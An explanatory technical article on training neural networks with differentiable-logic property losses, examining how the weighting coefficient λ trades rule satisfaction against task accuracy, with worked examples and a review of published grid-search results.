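# Balancing Logical Property Losses Against Task Accuracy in Neural Network Training

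## Training on data and on a logical property together

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets from examples. For a classifier, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the correct label, and a formula called the loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small changes to the parameters. Networks trained only on examples often break rules that their designers take for granted but that the ordinary loss does not include. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. These networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is dangerously close.

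In property-driven training, an engineer writes a rule as a logical formula, and a translation turns the formula into a property loss. Gradient descent minimizes this loss together with the task loss, which measures error on the labels. The coefficient λ sets how much the property loss counts, and choosing it is the hard part. If λ is too small, the rule has no effect, but if it is too large, the network may satisfy the rule and predict the wrong labels.

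### From a rule about traffic signs to a number

In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) trained a network on photographs of German road signs to output a probability for each class of sign. They sorted the classes into six groups, such as speed limits, danger signs and mandatory signs, and added a constraint that the total probability in each group be either at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. A network that satisfies the constraint puts at least 0.98 of the probability on one group, even when that probability is split between signs within the group. If it misclassifies a 100 km/h limit, it is then more likely to output another speed limit than a stop sign. The idea comes from *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to everyday photographs, grouping "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" as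 people.

A formula is either true or false, and gradient descent can do nothing with an answer of that kind. It needs a number that shrinks as the network comes closer to obeying. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for producing one. DL2 (the name stands for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic) uses these:

- "x is at most y" becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x overshoots;
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B;
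- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to speed limits, 0.3 to danger signs and zero to the other four groups. For speed limits, "at most 0.02" fails by 0.68 and "at least 0.98" fails by 0.28, so the "or" gives 0.68 × 0.28, about 0.19. Danger signs give the same product with the factors swapped. The other four groups satisfy "at most 0.02", so their products are zero. The "and" over all six groups adds these products, giving about 0.38. If the split were 0.9 to 0.1, the total would be about 0.14, and at 0.98 to 0.02 it would be zero. DL2 handles an "if A then B" rule with the same operations by rewriting it as "not A, or B" and pushing the "not" inwards until it reverses a comparison.

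Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem does not explain why a lower loss should mean better satisfaction of the formula, although in experiments it generally does.

Fuzzy logics, the main alternative, give every formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully true. They combine these degrees with functions such as the minimum or the product for "and". The property loss is one minus the property's degree of truth.

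A coefficient λ that suits one logic may be badly wrong for another, even with the same network and the same rule, because the choice of logic changes the scale of the property loss. In DL2, the false claim "21,000 is at most 20,000" produces a loss a thousand times as large as "21 is at most 20" does. The fuzzy comparison that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2024 divides the overshoot by the combined size of the two numbers, so both claims produce a loss of about 0.024. A fuzzy loss can never exceed 1, while a DL2 loss has no upper limit.

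### The total loss, and the search for counterexamples

The quantity that training minimises is

total loss = task loss + λ × property loss.

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) uses this form, with cross-entropy as the task loss. Cross-entropy is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Other papers put a coefficient on each part, or multiply the task loss by λ and the property loss by 1 − λ. Apart from an overall scale, only the ratio of the two coefficients matters, so a λ of 0.8 in that last form is equivalent to a λ of 0.25 in the form above.

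The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way. Since the total loss is a sum, so is its gradient, and one update reads

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of task loss + λ × gradient of property loss),

where θ stands for the parameters and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. With λ at zero this is ordinary training, which gives the baseline that experiments compare against. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, point out that in DL2 and in the fuzzy logics the property gradient vanishes as soon as the property holds. From there on the task gradient acts alone, whatever λ is, until the network breaks the rule again.

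So far the rule has applied to one photograph at a time, but most rules of interest must hold throughout a region of inputs. In the 2024 traffic-sign experiment, the group rule had to hold for every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 16/255 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a drone controller, the region is more naturally a box that sets lower and upper limits on each sensor reading. Both kinds of region contain far too many points to check one by one.

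Instead of checking every point in a region, Fischer and colleagues train on the worst point that a search can find. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a point in the region, takes a step that makes the violation worse, moves the point back to the nearest place inside the region if the step has left it, and repeats. The final point, x\*, is the candidate counterexample. Training alternates between finding x\* for the current parameters and making one update to lower the task loss at the original input plus λ times the property loss at x\*. Fischer and colleagues describe this as a game between an optimizer and an adversary. In their experiments, rules about the training inputs themselves roughly doubled the time for each pass through the data, and rules about regions multiplied it by about ten.

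An alternative to the projection step is to let the search leave the region and add a penalty to its loss when it does. Fischer and colleagues found the resulting sum hard to minimise, because its two terms differ in magnitude and the optimizer greedily reduces one of them. Projection avoids this problem by removing the penalty term. The network's total loss is also a sum of terms with different magnitudes, but no such simple projection is available for it.

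The search can also fail. Plain PGD depends heavily on its step size, so Flinkow and colleagues used Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size. They used 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts, and doubled the number of steps when they tested the finished network.

### Measuring accuracy and satisfaction

Prediction accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly. For networks that output a quantity instead of a class, such as the drone controller, an error measure replaces accuracy, usually the root mean squared error.

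Two common measures of how well a network satisfies the property come from *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021). Constraint accuracy is the share of points, drawn at random from the region around each test input, at which the property holds. It estimates how often an ordinary user would run into a violation. Constraint security is the share of test inputs for which the property still holds at x\*, the point that the counterexample search returns. It estimates how hard it is to find a violation deliberately.

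Constraint accuracy and constraint security can differ widely. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Flinkow and colleagues tested the rule that no output probability may move by more than 0.1 when each pixel changes by up to 0.4. Their baseline had a constraint accuracy of 79.41% and a constraint security of 0.02%. Random points in a high-dimensional space seldom land where a rule is violated. Casadio and colleagues saw so little value in the sampled figures, which were 98% or higher for two robustness rules, that they left them out of their detailed discussion. They also warn that Fischer and colleagues use "constraint accuracy" to mean what is called constraint security here.

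Even constraint security can overstate how often a network satisfies the property, because it counts every failed search for a counterexample as a success. A formal verifier checks the entire region and can prove that no counterexample exists. In 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train networks to keep clothing and footwear apart in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of garments. Constraint security averaged 99.8%, but the verifier could prove the property for 31.0% of the images it examined and ran out of time on another 36.6%.

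### An example with one parameter

The balance is easier to see with a single parameter θ and no images at all. Let the task loss be

(θ − 1)²/2,

which is smallest at θ = 1, the value that fits the data best. Let the property be that θ is at most 0.4. DL2 translates it into the property loss

max(θ − 0.4, 0).

No value of θ brings both losses to zero. The value of θ that best fits the data breaks the rule by 0.6, and the best value that obeys the rule, θ = 0.4, has a task loss of 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

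The slope of the task loss is θ − 1. The slope of the property loss is 1 when θ is above 0.4 and 0 when it is below. If training starts at θ = 0, only the task loss has a nonzero slope, so θ rises. If it starts at θ = 2, both losses push θ down, so there is nothing to balance. Between 0.4 and 1, the task loss pushes θ up with a force that fades as θ nears 1, while the property loss pushes it down with a constant force of λ. This is a gradient conflict, meaning that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. The values from 0.4 to 1 form a Pareto front, the set of compromises where improving one loss always worsens the other. Methods for setting λ differ in where on this front θ settles, and in whether it settles at all.

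### When the two goals agree and when they clash

The one-parameter example is constructed so that the data and the property conflict. With a real network, nobody can be sure beforehand whether the property follows from the data.

Agreement between the logical property and the data is most valuable when labels are scarce. Fischer and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, using labels for only a fifth of the training images and applying the group rule to a further three fifths without labels. Prediction accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. In another experiment, they trained a network without any labels to predict the shortest distance from one point of a graph to every other. Training on the logical conditions that such distances obey brought the mean squared error down to 0.1030, compared with 0.0895 for a network trained on the correct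 answers. Those conditions come close to defining the answer, whereas most rules constrain it less.

A network can satisfy a less restrictive rule without learning anything from it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which images of the digit 6 have no labels, so the network has to learn to recognise them from a rule about rotated images. Networks trained with several established methods satisfied the rule by suppressing the other digit in it, and never learned to recognise a 6.

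Noisy labels ought to be another favourable case, since a sound rule could counteract a wrong label. In their 2023 study, Flinkow and colleagues tried to create such a case by keeping only part of each dataset (a tenth of Fashion-MNIST, for instance) and giving 10% of the examples incorrect labels. Prediction accuracy still fell below the baseline in 21 of the 23 combinations of dataset and logic that they report. They suggest that the rules may not have held any knowledge useful for prediction, or may conflict with generalisation in the way robustness is thought to. The first explanation is plausible for at least one rule, which required a car to resemble a truck more than a dog, because this does not help to tell cars from trucks.

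Robustness rules, which forbid large changes in the output when the input changes slightly, are the best-known source of conflict. Casadio and colleagues explain that some images are ambiguous, and a small change to one of these should ideally alter its class. A rule that forbids this everywhere contradicts the correct answer near such images, so a network trained on a dataset with many of them could lose a good deal of accuracy. They add that other researchers have seen the conflict disappear as the training set grows.

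The wording of a rule also affects what λ controls. One popular robustness rule requires the probability of the correct class to stay above 0.52 throughout the region around an input. This penalises a network whose output is constant across the region but wrong, so the property loss partly measures task accuracy, and λ no longer weights robustness separately from accuracy. Casadio and colleagues recommend comparing the network's output at the changed input with its output at the original input.

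Sometimes the rule is wrong. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write the formulas from plain descriptions, and they distinguish formulas that are too permissive from formulas that are too strict. A formula that is too strict excludes some correct answers. The network can never give those answers if the formula is built into its output layer, whereas using the formula as a loss only biases training against them, by an amount that depends on λ.

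Whether the two losses agree can also change during a training run. In the earlier example, the network puts 0.7 on speed limits and 0.3 on danger signs. Either group can satisfy the group rule, and the rule's gradient pushes the larger share up and the smaller one down. If the photograph shows a speed limit, the task loss pushes in the same direction. If it shows a danger sign, the property loss reinforces the network's mistake while the task loss pushes against it. This conflict often occurs early in training, when mistakes are common. For two other rules in their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained on the task loss alone for the first ten passes through the data, so that the network could already make accurate predictions when they added the property loss.

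## What a fixed coefficient can and cannot achieve

The simplest way to set λ is to pick a value before training and keep it fixed. How well this works depends as much on the shape of the property loss as on the value chosen. The one-parameter example is simple enough to solve exactly, and the solutions show why.

### Hinge and squared penalties

DL2's loss for the rule that θ is at most 0.4 is a hinge, a function that is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line. Training minimises

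(θ − 1)²/2 + λ × max(θ − 0.4, 0).

Above 0.4, the slope of this sum is θ − 1 + λ, which is zero at θ = 1 − λ. So θ settles at 0.9 when λ is 0.1, and at 0.7 when λ is 0.3, which still breaks the rule by 0.3. When λ is 0.6, θ settles at 0.4, where the task loss is 0.18. Every larger λ also gives 0.4, because the hinge is flat below that point and the task loss pushes θ back up.

Squaring the violation looks like a small change. The penalty becomes

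(λ/2) × max(θ − 0.4, 0)²,

and the total is now smallest at θ = (1 + 0.4λ)/(1 + λ), which breaks the rule by 0.6/(1 + λ). That is 0.3 when λ is 1, 0.06 when λ is 9 and 0.006 when λ is 99. It is never zero. Close to the boundary the slope of the squared penalty shrinks to nothing, while the task loss goes on pushing with a force of 0.6, so the two always balance on the wrong side of 0.4.

Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* (2006) covers both penalties in its chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*. They call a penalty exact if some finite coefficient makes a single minimisation return the true constrained solution. The hinge penalty is exact. The squared penalty is not, so it is usually minimised repeatedly with a growing coefficient, starting each time from the previous answer. This becomes harder as the coefficient grows because the penalised loss curves more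 sharply. In the example, its curvature above 0.4 is 1 + λ, so with λ at 99, gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.02.

The number 0.6 appears in both solutions. It is the slope of the task loss at the boundary, or how fast the task loss would fall if the limit of 0.4 were slightly looser. This is the rule's Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which methods that update a multiplier during training are designed to find. For the hinge in this example, 0.6 is the threshold that λ has to reach. For the square, λ times the remaining violation approaches 0.6 as λ grows. At λ = 99, the product is 99 × 0.006 = 0.594.

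The kink at 0.4 gives the hinge a practical drawback of its own. With λ at 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent from just above 0.4 takes θ down to 0.26, two more bring it back to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. With λ at 20, the same step takes θ down to about −1.5, and the task loss gradient takes about fourteen steps to bring it back. Both values of λ give the same minimum, but training with the larger one spends most of its time far from it. A smaller learning rate shrinks the swings.

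The constraint loss and the task loss also compete in a real network. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022) describes a network that learns movement paths from demonstrations under logical constraints, such as avoiding a ball. Slight violations remained after training because the loss on the demonstrated path also influenced the result. When the coefficient on the constraint loss was raised to 4, the path avoided the ball and passed closer to a point it was supposed to reach.

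### The Pareto front and its convex envelope

In the hinge example, intermediate values of λ gave intermediate compromises, but this depends on the shape of the Pareto front. Each possible setting of the parameters can be plotted as a point, with property loss on the horizontal axis and task loss on the vertical axis. Points towards the lower left are better on both losses, and the Pareto front is the lower-left edge of the cloud of points.

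For the one-parameter example, the front is a curve. If v is the violation, the task loss is (0.6 − v)²/2, which falls from 0.18 at v = 0 to zero at v = 0.6. Points with the same total loss lie on a straight line of slope −λ, and minimising the total moves this line as far to the lower left as it can go while still touching an attainable point. Because the front curves towards the point where both losses are zero, a line of the right slope can touch it anywhere, and varying λ between 0 and 0.6 traces out the whole front.

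A front can also bulge the other way. A straight line sliding in from the upper right then stops at one of the ends, whatever its slope, and cannot reach the compromises in between. In general, minimising a weighted sum finds only the points of the front that lie on its convex envelope, which is the shape of a string pulled tight along the underside of the front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes this point about networks that learn several tasks at once, where a weighted sum of losses is the usual method. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums cannot reach the whole front in general, even for two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. Neither paper establishes how often an engineer would want one of the unreachable points.

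### The argument against fixed penalties

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) uses this geometry to make a general case against fixed coefficients. In the practice it criticises, an engineer needs some quantity g to stay at or below a level ε, and trains by minimising the task loss plus c × g, with a fixed c. The penalty applies to g itself and not to its excess over ε, so ε does not appear in the training objective.

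They accept that the practice can work for convex problems, where the loss curves have no bumps or bulges. In the one-parameter example, minimising (θ − 1)²/2 + 0.6 × θ gives θ = 0.4, but no other coefficient gives that result. A coefficient of 0.5 gives θ = 0.5, which breaks the rule, and 0.7 gives θ = 0.3, which increases the task loss more than the rule requires.

A non-convex problem may have no right coefficient. An example adapted from Degrave and Korshunova's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021) is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most ε. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 while sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the best permitted x is the largest one. If ε is 0.6, the best x is about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

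The penalised version minimises cos x + c × sin x. Its second derivative is −(cos x + c × sin x), which is negative between the two ends of the interval, so the curve is a dome with its lowest point at one end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the rule has no effect. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x is 1 instead of 0.8. At c = 1 the two ends tie. No coefficient gives the right answer, not even the Lagrange multiplier, which is 0.75 here. The front in this problem is a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner, and the right answer lies between its ends.

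An engineer cannot easily check for such a bulge beforehand. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the engineer would need to know the front around the required level, which amounts to having already solved the constrained problem.

They have two further complaints, which apply even when a suitable coefficient exists. The first is that it is hard to find. A coefficient has no units or meaning of its own, its effect on the result is often nonlinear, and a value that suits one network or task may fail on another. Having several constraints makes the search harder, because the engineer has to choose their coefficients jointly. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and none of twenty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude produced that figure.

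The other complaint is about accountability. If a requirement is written as "at most ε", anyone who relaxes it has to change ε, and others can see the change and object. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that must have no fairness gap between groups, but whose developers accept a small gap to gain accuracy and then report only the accuracy.

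### Penalties on the violation alone

How much of this applies to training with a differentiable logic? Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise the violation and not the constrained quantity itself. DL2's translation of "x is at most y" does exactly that. In the cosine problem it turns the rule into max(sin x − ε, 0), and training minimises

cos x + c × max(sin x − ε, 0).

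Up to the boundary, where sin x = ε, the penalty is zero and cos x falls as x grows, so the lowest point is at the boundary, with a value of √(1 − ε²). Beyond the boundary the curve is again dome-shaped, so its lowest point is either the boundary or π/2, where the value is c × (1 − ε). The boundary is lower when c exceeds √(1 − ε²)/(1 − ε), which simplifies to √((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.6 this threshold is 2, so any coefficient above 2 puts the minimum at the constrained answer, which no coefficient on sin x itself can do.

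The shape of the front explains the difference. Measuring only the violation removes the part of the quarter circle where the rule holds with room to spare, so the constrained solution becomes the left-hand end of the remaining arc. Minimizing the weighted sum with a large enough coefficient always gives this end, but no coefficient gives a point in the arc's interior, because the front bulges. With ε at 0.6, a coefficient below 2 gives x = π/2 and a violation of 0.4, and one above 2 gives no violation. An engineer who would accept sin x = 0.7 cannot reach it by adjusting c and has to set ε to 0.7 instead.

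Gradient descent may not find the right minimum even when the loss has one. Nocedal and Wright's theorem on the hinge penalty guarantees only a local minimum at the constrained solution once the coefficient exceeds the Lagrange multiplier. In the cosine problem this happens at 0.75, well below the threshold of 2. The other end, x = π/2, is also a local minimum, however large c is. The sine peaks there, so the penalty has zero gradient, while the slope of cos x is −1, which keeps gradient descent at that end. With c at 10, any run that starts above x ≈ 1.47 ends at π/2 with the rule broken. A run that first minimised the task loss alone would also end there, and switching on the penalty afterwards would not move it. This does not prove that a warm-up on the task loss harms networks, which have far more directions in which to escape, but it does show that a large coefficient does not always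 fix a violation.

DL2 uses hinges for a single comparison and for comparisons joined by "and", but it multiplies the two losses in an "or". In the traffic-sign rule, as the probability of speed limits approaches the upper limit of 0.98, its shortfall shrinks to zero while its excess over the lower limit of 0.02 stays close to 0.96. The product therefore behaves like a hinge with a slope of about 0.96, and a finite λ is enough. A finite λ is not enough when both alternatives become true at the same point. For example, "θ is at most 0.4, or θ is at most 0.4" means the same as the original rule, but DL2 turns it into the square of the violation, so no λ brings θ all the way to 0.4.

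### Losses that keep rewarding a satisfied rule

Some newer logics are designed without the flat part of the hinge. One is Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), for which Flinkow and colleagues reported experiments in 2026. Its loss for "x is at most y" is x − y. The constraint is satisfied when the loss is zero or below, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A logic derived from Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for rules about signals over time, shares this feature.

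In the one-parameter example, the QLL loss is θ − 0.4, and the total is smallest at θ = 1 − λ for every λ, including values above 0.6. At λ = 1, θ falls to 0 and the task loss rises to 0.5, although the rule can be satisfied with a task loss of 0.18. In the cosine problem, the loss is sin x − ε, which differs from sin x only by a constant, so the impossibility result applies in full. For a single comparison, then, using QLL with a fixed λ is the same practice that Ramirez and colleagues criticise. The level ε appears in the formula but does not affect where the minimum lies.

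The extra margin can still be worth having. Flinkow and colleagues tested a rule with a single comparison, which required the network's score for the correct class to stay above a threshold when each pixel of a handwritten digit changed by up to 0.1. DL2 and QLL differ on such a rule only in whether the loss stops at zero. A formal verifier proved the rule for 24.2% of the images it examined after DL2 training, and for 93.4% after QLL training. Prediction accuracy was 97.6% with DL2 and 97.5% with QLL. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that QLL's persistent gradient is part of the reason, because the counterexample search needs a slope to follow even where the rule already holds.

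An engineer can also get a margin from a hinge loss by training on a stricter rule than the one the network must satisfy. The same experiments suggest how well this works. When the verifier allowed pixel changes of only 0.05, half the limit used in training, it proved the rule for 95.6% of images after DL2 training, compared with 66.6% for the baseline. The engineer sets this margin explicitly in the rule, whereas under QLL its size is a by-product of λ.

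### Why the same λ means different things

Fuzzy and DL2 losses differ in scale, and Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* that STL values can lie anywhere on the number line. The one-parameter example shows how such differences affect λ. Only the translation of the rule changes between rows of the table, while the task loss and the rule's meaning stay the same. The fuzzy rows use the comparison from the 2023 study by Flinkow and colleagues, which divides by the combined size of the two numbers plus 0.05.

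| Property loss for "θ is at most 0.4" | Smallest λ that makes θ obey | Effect of a larger λ on the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.6 | none |
| DL2, with θ expressed as a percentage | 0.006 | none |
| DL2, rule stated twice with "and" | 0.3 | none |
| DL2, rule stated twice with "or" | no λ is enough | θ creeps closer to 0.4 |
| Fuzzy comparison | about 0.53 | none |
| Fuzzy comparison, with θ expressed as a percentage | about 0.50 | none |
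| QLL | 0.6 | θ drops further below 0.4 |
| QLL, rule stated twice with "and" | 0.6 | θ drops further below 0.4 |

Changing the units shifts the DL2 threshold a hundredfold but hardly affects the fuzzy one. With the fuzzy comparison, however, θ jumps from about 0.58 to 0.4 as λ passes 0.53, and no λ gives a value in between. This happens because the fuzzy comparison divides by the size of the numbers, which bends the front outwards. The choice of logic can therefore make part of the front unreachable in a problem where all of it was otherwise reachable.

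Fuzzy losses also have an upper limit of 1, so breaking the rule on one example can add at most λ to that example's total loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it is 4.6 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01. If obeying the rule on an image would raise the cross-entropy by more than λ, that image's total loss is lowest when the network breaks the rule.

Long formulas raise a similar issue. DL2 translates "and" as a sum, so the gradient can grow with the length of the formula. For example, one rule for Fashion-MNIST separates clothing from footwear by requiring the correct class to score at least as high as every class in the other group. The rule covers five clothing classes and three footwear classes, so a picture of a boot has to pass five comparisons and a picture of a coat only three. With a single λ, DL2 can therefore produce a larger gradient for boots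 than for coats.

In fuzzy logics that multiply degrees of truth, ten conditions that are each 0.9 true give a product of about 0.35, and fifty give about 0.005. With fifty, the property loss is close to its maximum of 1, but improving any one condition barely changes it, so the gradient is small when the rule appears most violated. In QLL, an "and" divides a fixed amount of gradient among its parts and gives most of it to the part that the network violates most. Repeating a condition adds only a constant to the loss, so the last two rows of the table have the same threshold.

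The share of examples that break the rule also affects the average property gradient. Under DL2 or a fuzzy logic, examples that satisfy the rule contribute no property gradient, so the average shrinks as more examples comply, even with λ fixed. Under QLL, every example contributes a gradient throughout training. A λ that has only a weak effect late in a DL2 run may therefore be far too strong for QLL.

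In 2023, Flinkow and colleagues picked a coefficient for each logic by trial. For one rule on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, their choices ranged from 0.4 for DL2 to 10 for one of the fuzzy implications. For the traffic-sign rule, DL2 needed 7. One likely reason is that the "or" in that rule multiplies numbers below 1, which makes the loss small.

Some of the confusion comes only from notation. The 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues multiplies the task loss by λ and the property loss by 1 − λ, so raising λ weakens the rule, and the hinge example satisfies the rule only when λ is at most 0.625. Scaling the task gradient by λ also acts like a lower learning rate in plain gradient descent.

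A published λ therefore gives little indication of how strongly the rule acted unless it is reported with the logic, the formula and the convention used.

### The case for a fixed coefficient

Fixed coefficients are nevertheless common. *You Only Train Once* (2025) reports a quick check of the first twenty papers in the online list for CVPR 2024, a large computer vision conference. Ten of them minimised a weighted sum of different losses.

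Ramirez and colleagues themselves list the advantages of a fixed coefficient. A weighted sum is a single number that any standard training program can minimise with the usual optimizers and schedules. It works for any differentiable loss, and one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradient, covers both terms. Simplicity is a more persuasive advantage than speed. When they timed the alternative, in which a Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed coefficient, a run took about 5% longer in one experiment and under 2% longer in another. The extra computation a fixed coefficient requires comes from the runs spent looking for it. If the first guess is good enough, those runs are unnecessary, and Ramirez and colleagues grant that moderate tuning often produces an acceptable result.

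Constrained methods, the alternative to a fixed coefficient, also have problems. They can oscillate or diverge, they have to estimate violations from small batches of data, and some need extra settings to stay stable. With either approach, a property that holds on the training data may fail on new inputs.

Their strongest concession is that a strict constraint draws a sharper line than the problem warrants when the rule expresses a preference or stands in for something that has no clear threshold. Many rules in this field are like this. Ideally, a network that misclassifies a photograph of a man would answer "boy" and not "bicycle", but nobody would withdraw the network over one such mistake, so it is reasonable to accept slightly lower rule satisfaction in exchange for accuracy. The same is true when the rule may be wrong, because a moderate λ limits the damage. This reasoning doesn't apply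 to the ban on advising "clear of conflict" to an aircraft in danger, which is a safety requirement.

Even for a strict requirement, the objections to fixed coefficients are weaker when the property loss is a hinge. The required level appears in the formula, so anyone can check the finished network against it, and λ only has to be large enough rather than exactly right. How large it must be still depends on how steeply the task loss rises at the boundary. That slope is 0.6 in the one-parameter example, but in a network it is unknown before training and varies between inputs, so a λ that is ample for most images can be too small for the hardest ones.

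## Finding the coefficient by search, and how much results depend on it

Nobody can calculate a suitable λ before training, so the usual approach is to train the same network several times with different values and keep the one that works best. Flinkow and colleagues did this in their 2023 study for DL2 and several fuzzy logics. They published the coefficient they chose for each and openly acknowledged that the search had worked poorly.

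### A grid search on three datasets

They trained on 10% of Fashion-MNIST, 50% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of the German traffic signs, with the deliberately wrong labels described earlier. They randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the images. The rules applied only to the training images themselves, so they did not search for counterexamples.

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rule concerned similar classes. For example, if the network gives "dog" a probability of at least 0.1, it must give "cat" at least as high a probability as "truck". The full rule joins one such clause for each class with "and". The traffic-sign experiments used an earlier version of the group rule, with four groups of signs instead of six.

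The experiments compared one operation at a time, varying only the fuzzy "if A then B" on the first two datasets and only the fuzzy "and" on the traffic signs. The versions of "if A then B" differ considerably. If A is 0.6 true and B is 0.3 true, the rule is 0.3 true in Gödel's version, 0.5 in Goguen's, 0.58 in Reichenbach's and 0.7 in Łukasiewicz's. The same network outputs thus give a property loss of 0.7 with Gödel's version and 0.3 with Łukasiewicz's.

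For every combination of dataset and logic, they trained for 200 passes through the data with each of 15 values of λ: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, and the whole numbers from 1 to 10. They kept the value with the highest combined prediction and constraint accuracy. In the table, "sigmoidal" means Reichenbach's formula reshaped by an S-curve, and "squared" means the square root of the same formula applied to the squared truth degrees. Accuracies are percentages.

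| "If A then B" | Fashion-MNIST: λ | Prediction | Constraint | CIFAR-10: λ | Prediction | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 77.55 | 84.31 | – | 79.06 | 48.65 |
| DL2 | 0.6 | 77.88 | 89.15 | 0.4 | 78.55 | 52.21 |
| Gödel | 3 | 63.46 | 91.30 | 1.2 | 77.65 | 81.56 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.8 | 75.39 | 80.59 | 0.6 | 78.82 | 72.94 |
| Łukasiewicz | 4 | 64.64 | 97.28 | 6 | 76.06 | 87.75 |
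| Goguen | 3 | 67.25 | 95.54 | 10 | 74.83 | 88.67 |
| Reichenbach | 0.8 | 76.79 | 92.56 | 0.8 | 79.14 | 80.51 |
| Reichenbach, sigmoidal | 0.8 | 77.06 | 93.63 | 0.8 | 78.30 | 80.87 |
| Reichenbach, squared | 1 | 76.88 | 95.94 | 1.6 | 78.31 | 90.74 |
| Yager | 1 | 74.14 | 80.15 | 0.8 | 77.81 | 73.19 |

On CIFAR-10, Goguen training with λ = 10 raised constraint accuracy by 40 points and lowered prediction accuracy by about 4 points. The squared Reichenbach version, with λ = 1.6, did better on both measures.

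The traffic-sign results were closer together.

| "And" | λ | Prediction | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 89.93 | 49.97 |
| DL2 | 7 | 88.16 | 77.25 |
| Gödel | 5 | 88.38 | 74.20 |
| Łukasiewicz | 5 | 85.26 | 78.43 |
| Product | 5 | 86.52 | 77.56 |
| Yager | 5 | 87.47 | 76.47 |

Flinkow and colleagues write that every logic significantly improved constraint accuracy, but on Fashion-MNIST the Kleene-Dienes and Yager versions scored below the baseline on both measures. A search that includes λ = 0 should never choose a setting that does worse than the baseline on both, because training with λ = 0 is the baseline. Either they left out zero when choosing the best λ, or two runs with the same settings gave noticeably different results.

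The search grid is also uncertain. The chosen values 1.2 and 1.6 are not among the 15 listed, but a plot in Flinkow and colleagues' slides for the paper has points at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. At least one logic therefore had a finer search than the text describes. The λ chosen for Goguen, 10, is the largest value they tried, so the best value may be higher.

### Why the search was hard to shorten

The two accuracies did not change steadily with λ, so a few runs may not be enough to find a good value. The slides describe the effect of λ as "non-obvious, non-monotonic", and in the paper Flinkow and colleagues add that the shape of the curves makes it difficult to predict the result for an untried value.

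This is more surprising than it may seem, because exact minimisation would rule out part of it. Write T for the task loss and P for the property loss. Let θ₁ minimise the total loss for a coefficient λ₁, and let θ₂ minimise it for a larger coefficient λ₂. Each is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient:

T(θ₁) + λ₁P(θ₁) ≤ T(θ₂) + λ₁P(θ₂)

T(θ₂) + λ₂P(θ₂) ≤ T(θ₁) + λ₂P(θ₁).

Adding the two lines cancels the task losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(P(θ₂) − P(θ₁)) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, P(θ₂) cannot exceed P(θ₁). So if training always found the true minimum, a larger λ could never increase the property loss on the training data, whatever the shape of the Pareto front.

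The ups and downs must come from elsewhere. Gradient descent does not find the true minimum of a network's loss, and where it stops depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the examples. Also, constraint accuracy counts the inputs that satisfy the rule, while property loss measures the size of the violations, so replacing one large violation with many tiny ones can reduce both the loss and constraint accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and a single run for each λ can't show whether a dip is real or due to chance.

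They also tried to save time by searching with shorter runs, but the results did not necessarily carry over to full-length runs. This is probably because the average property gradient shrinks as more examples satisfy the property, so the same λ balances the two losses differently early in training than later.

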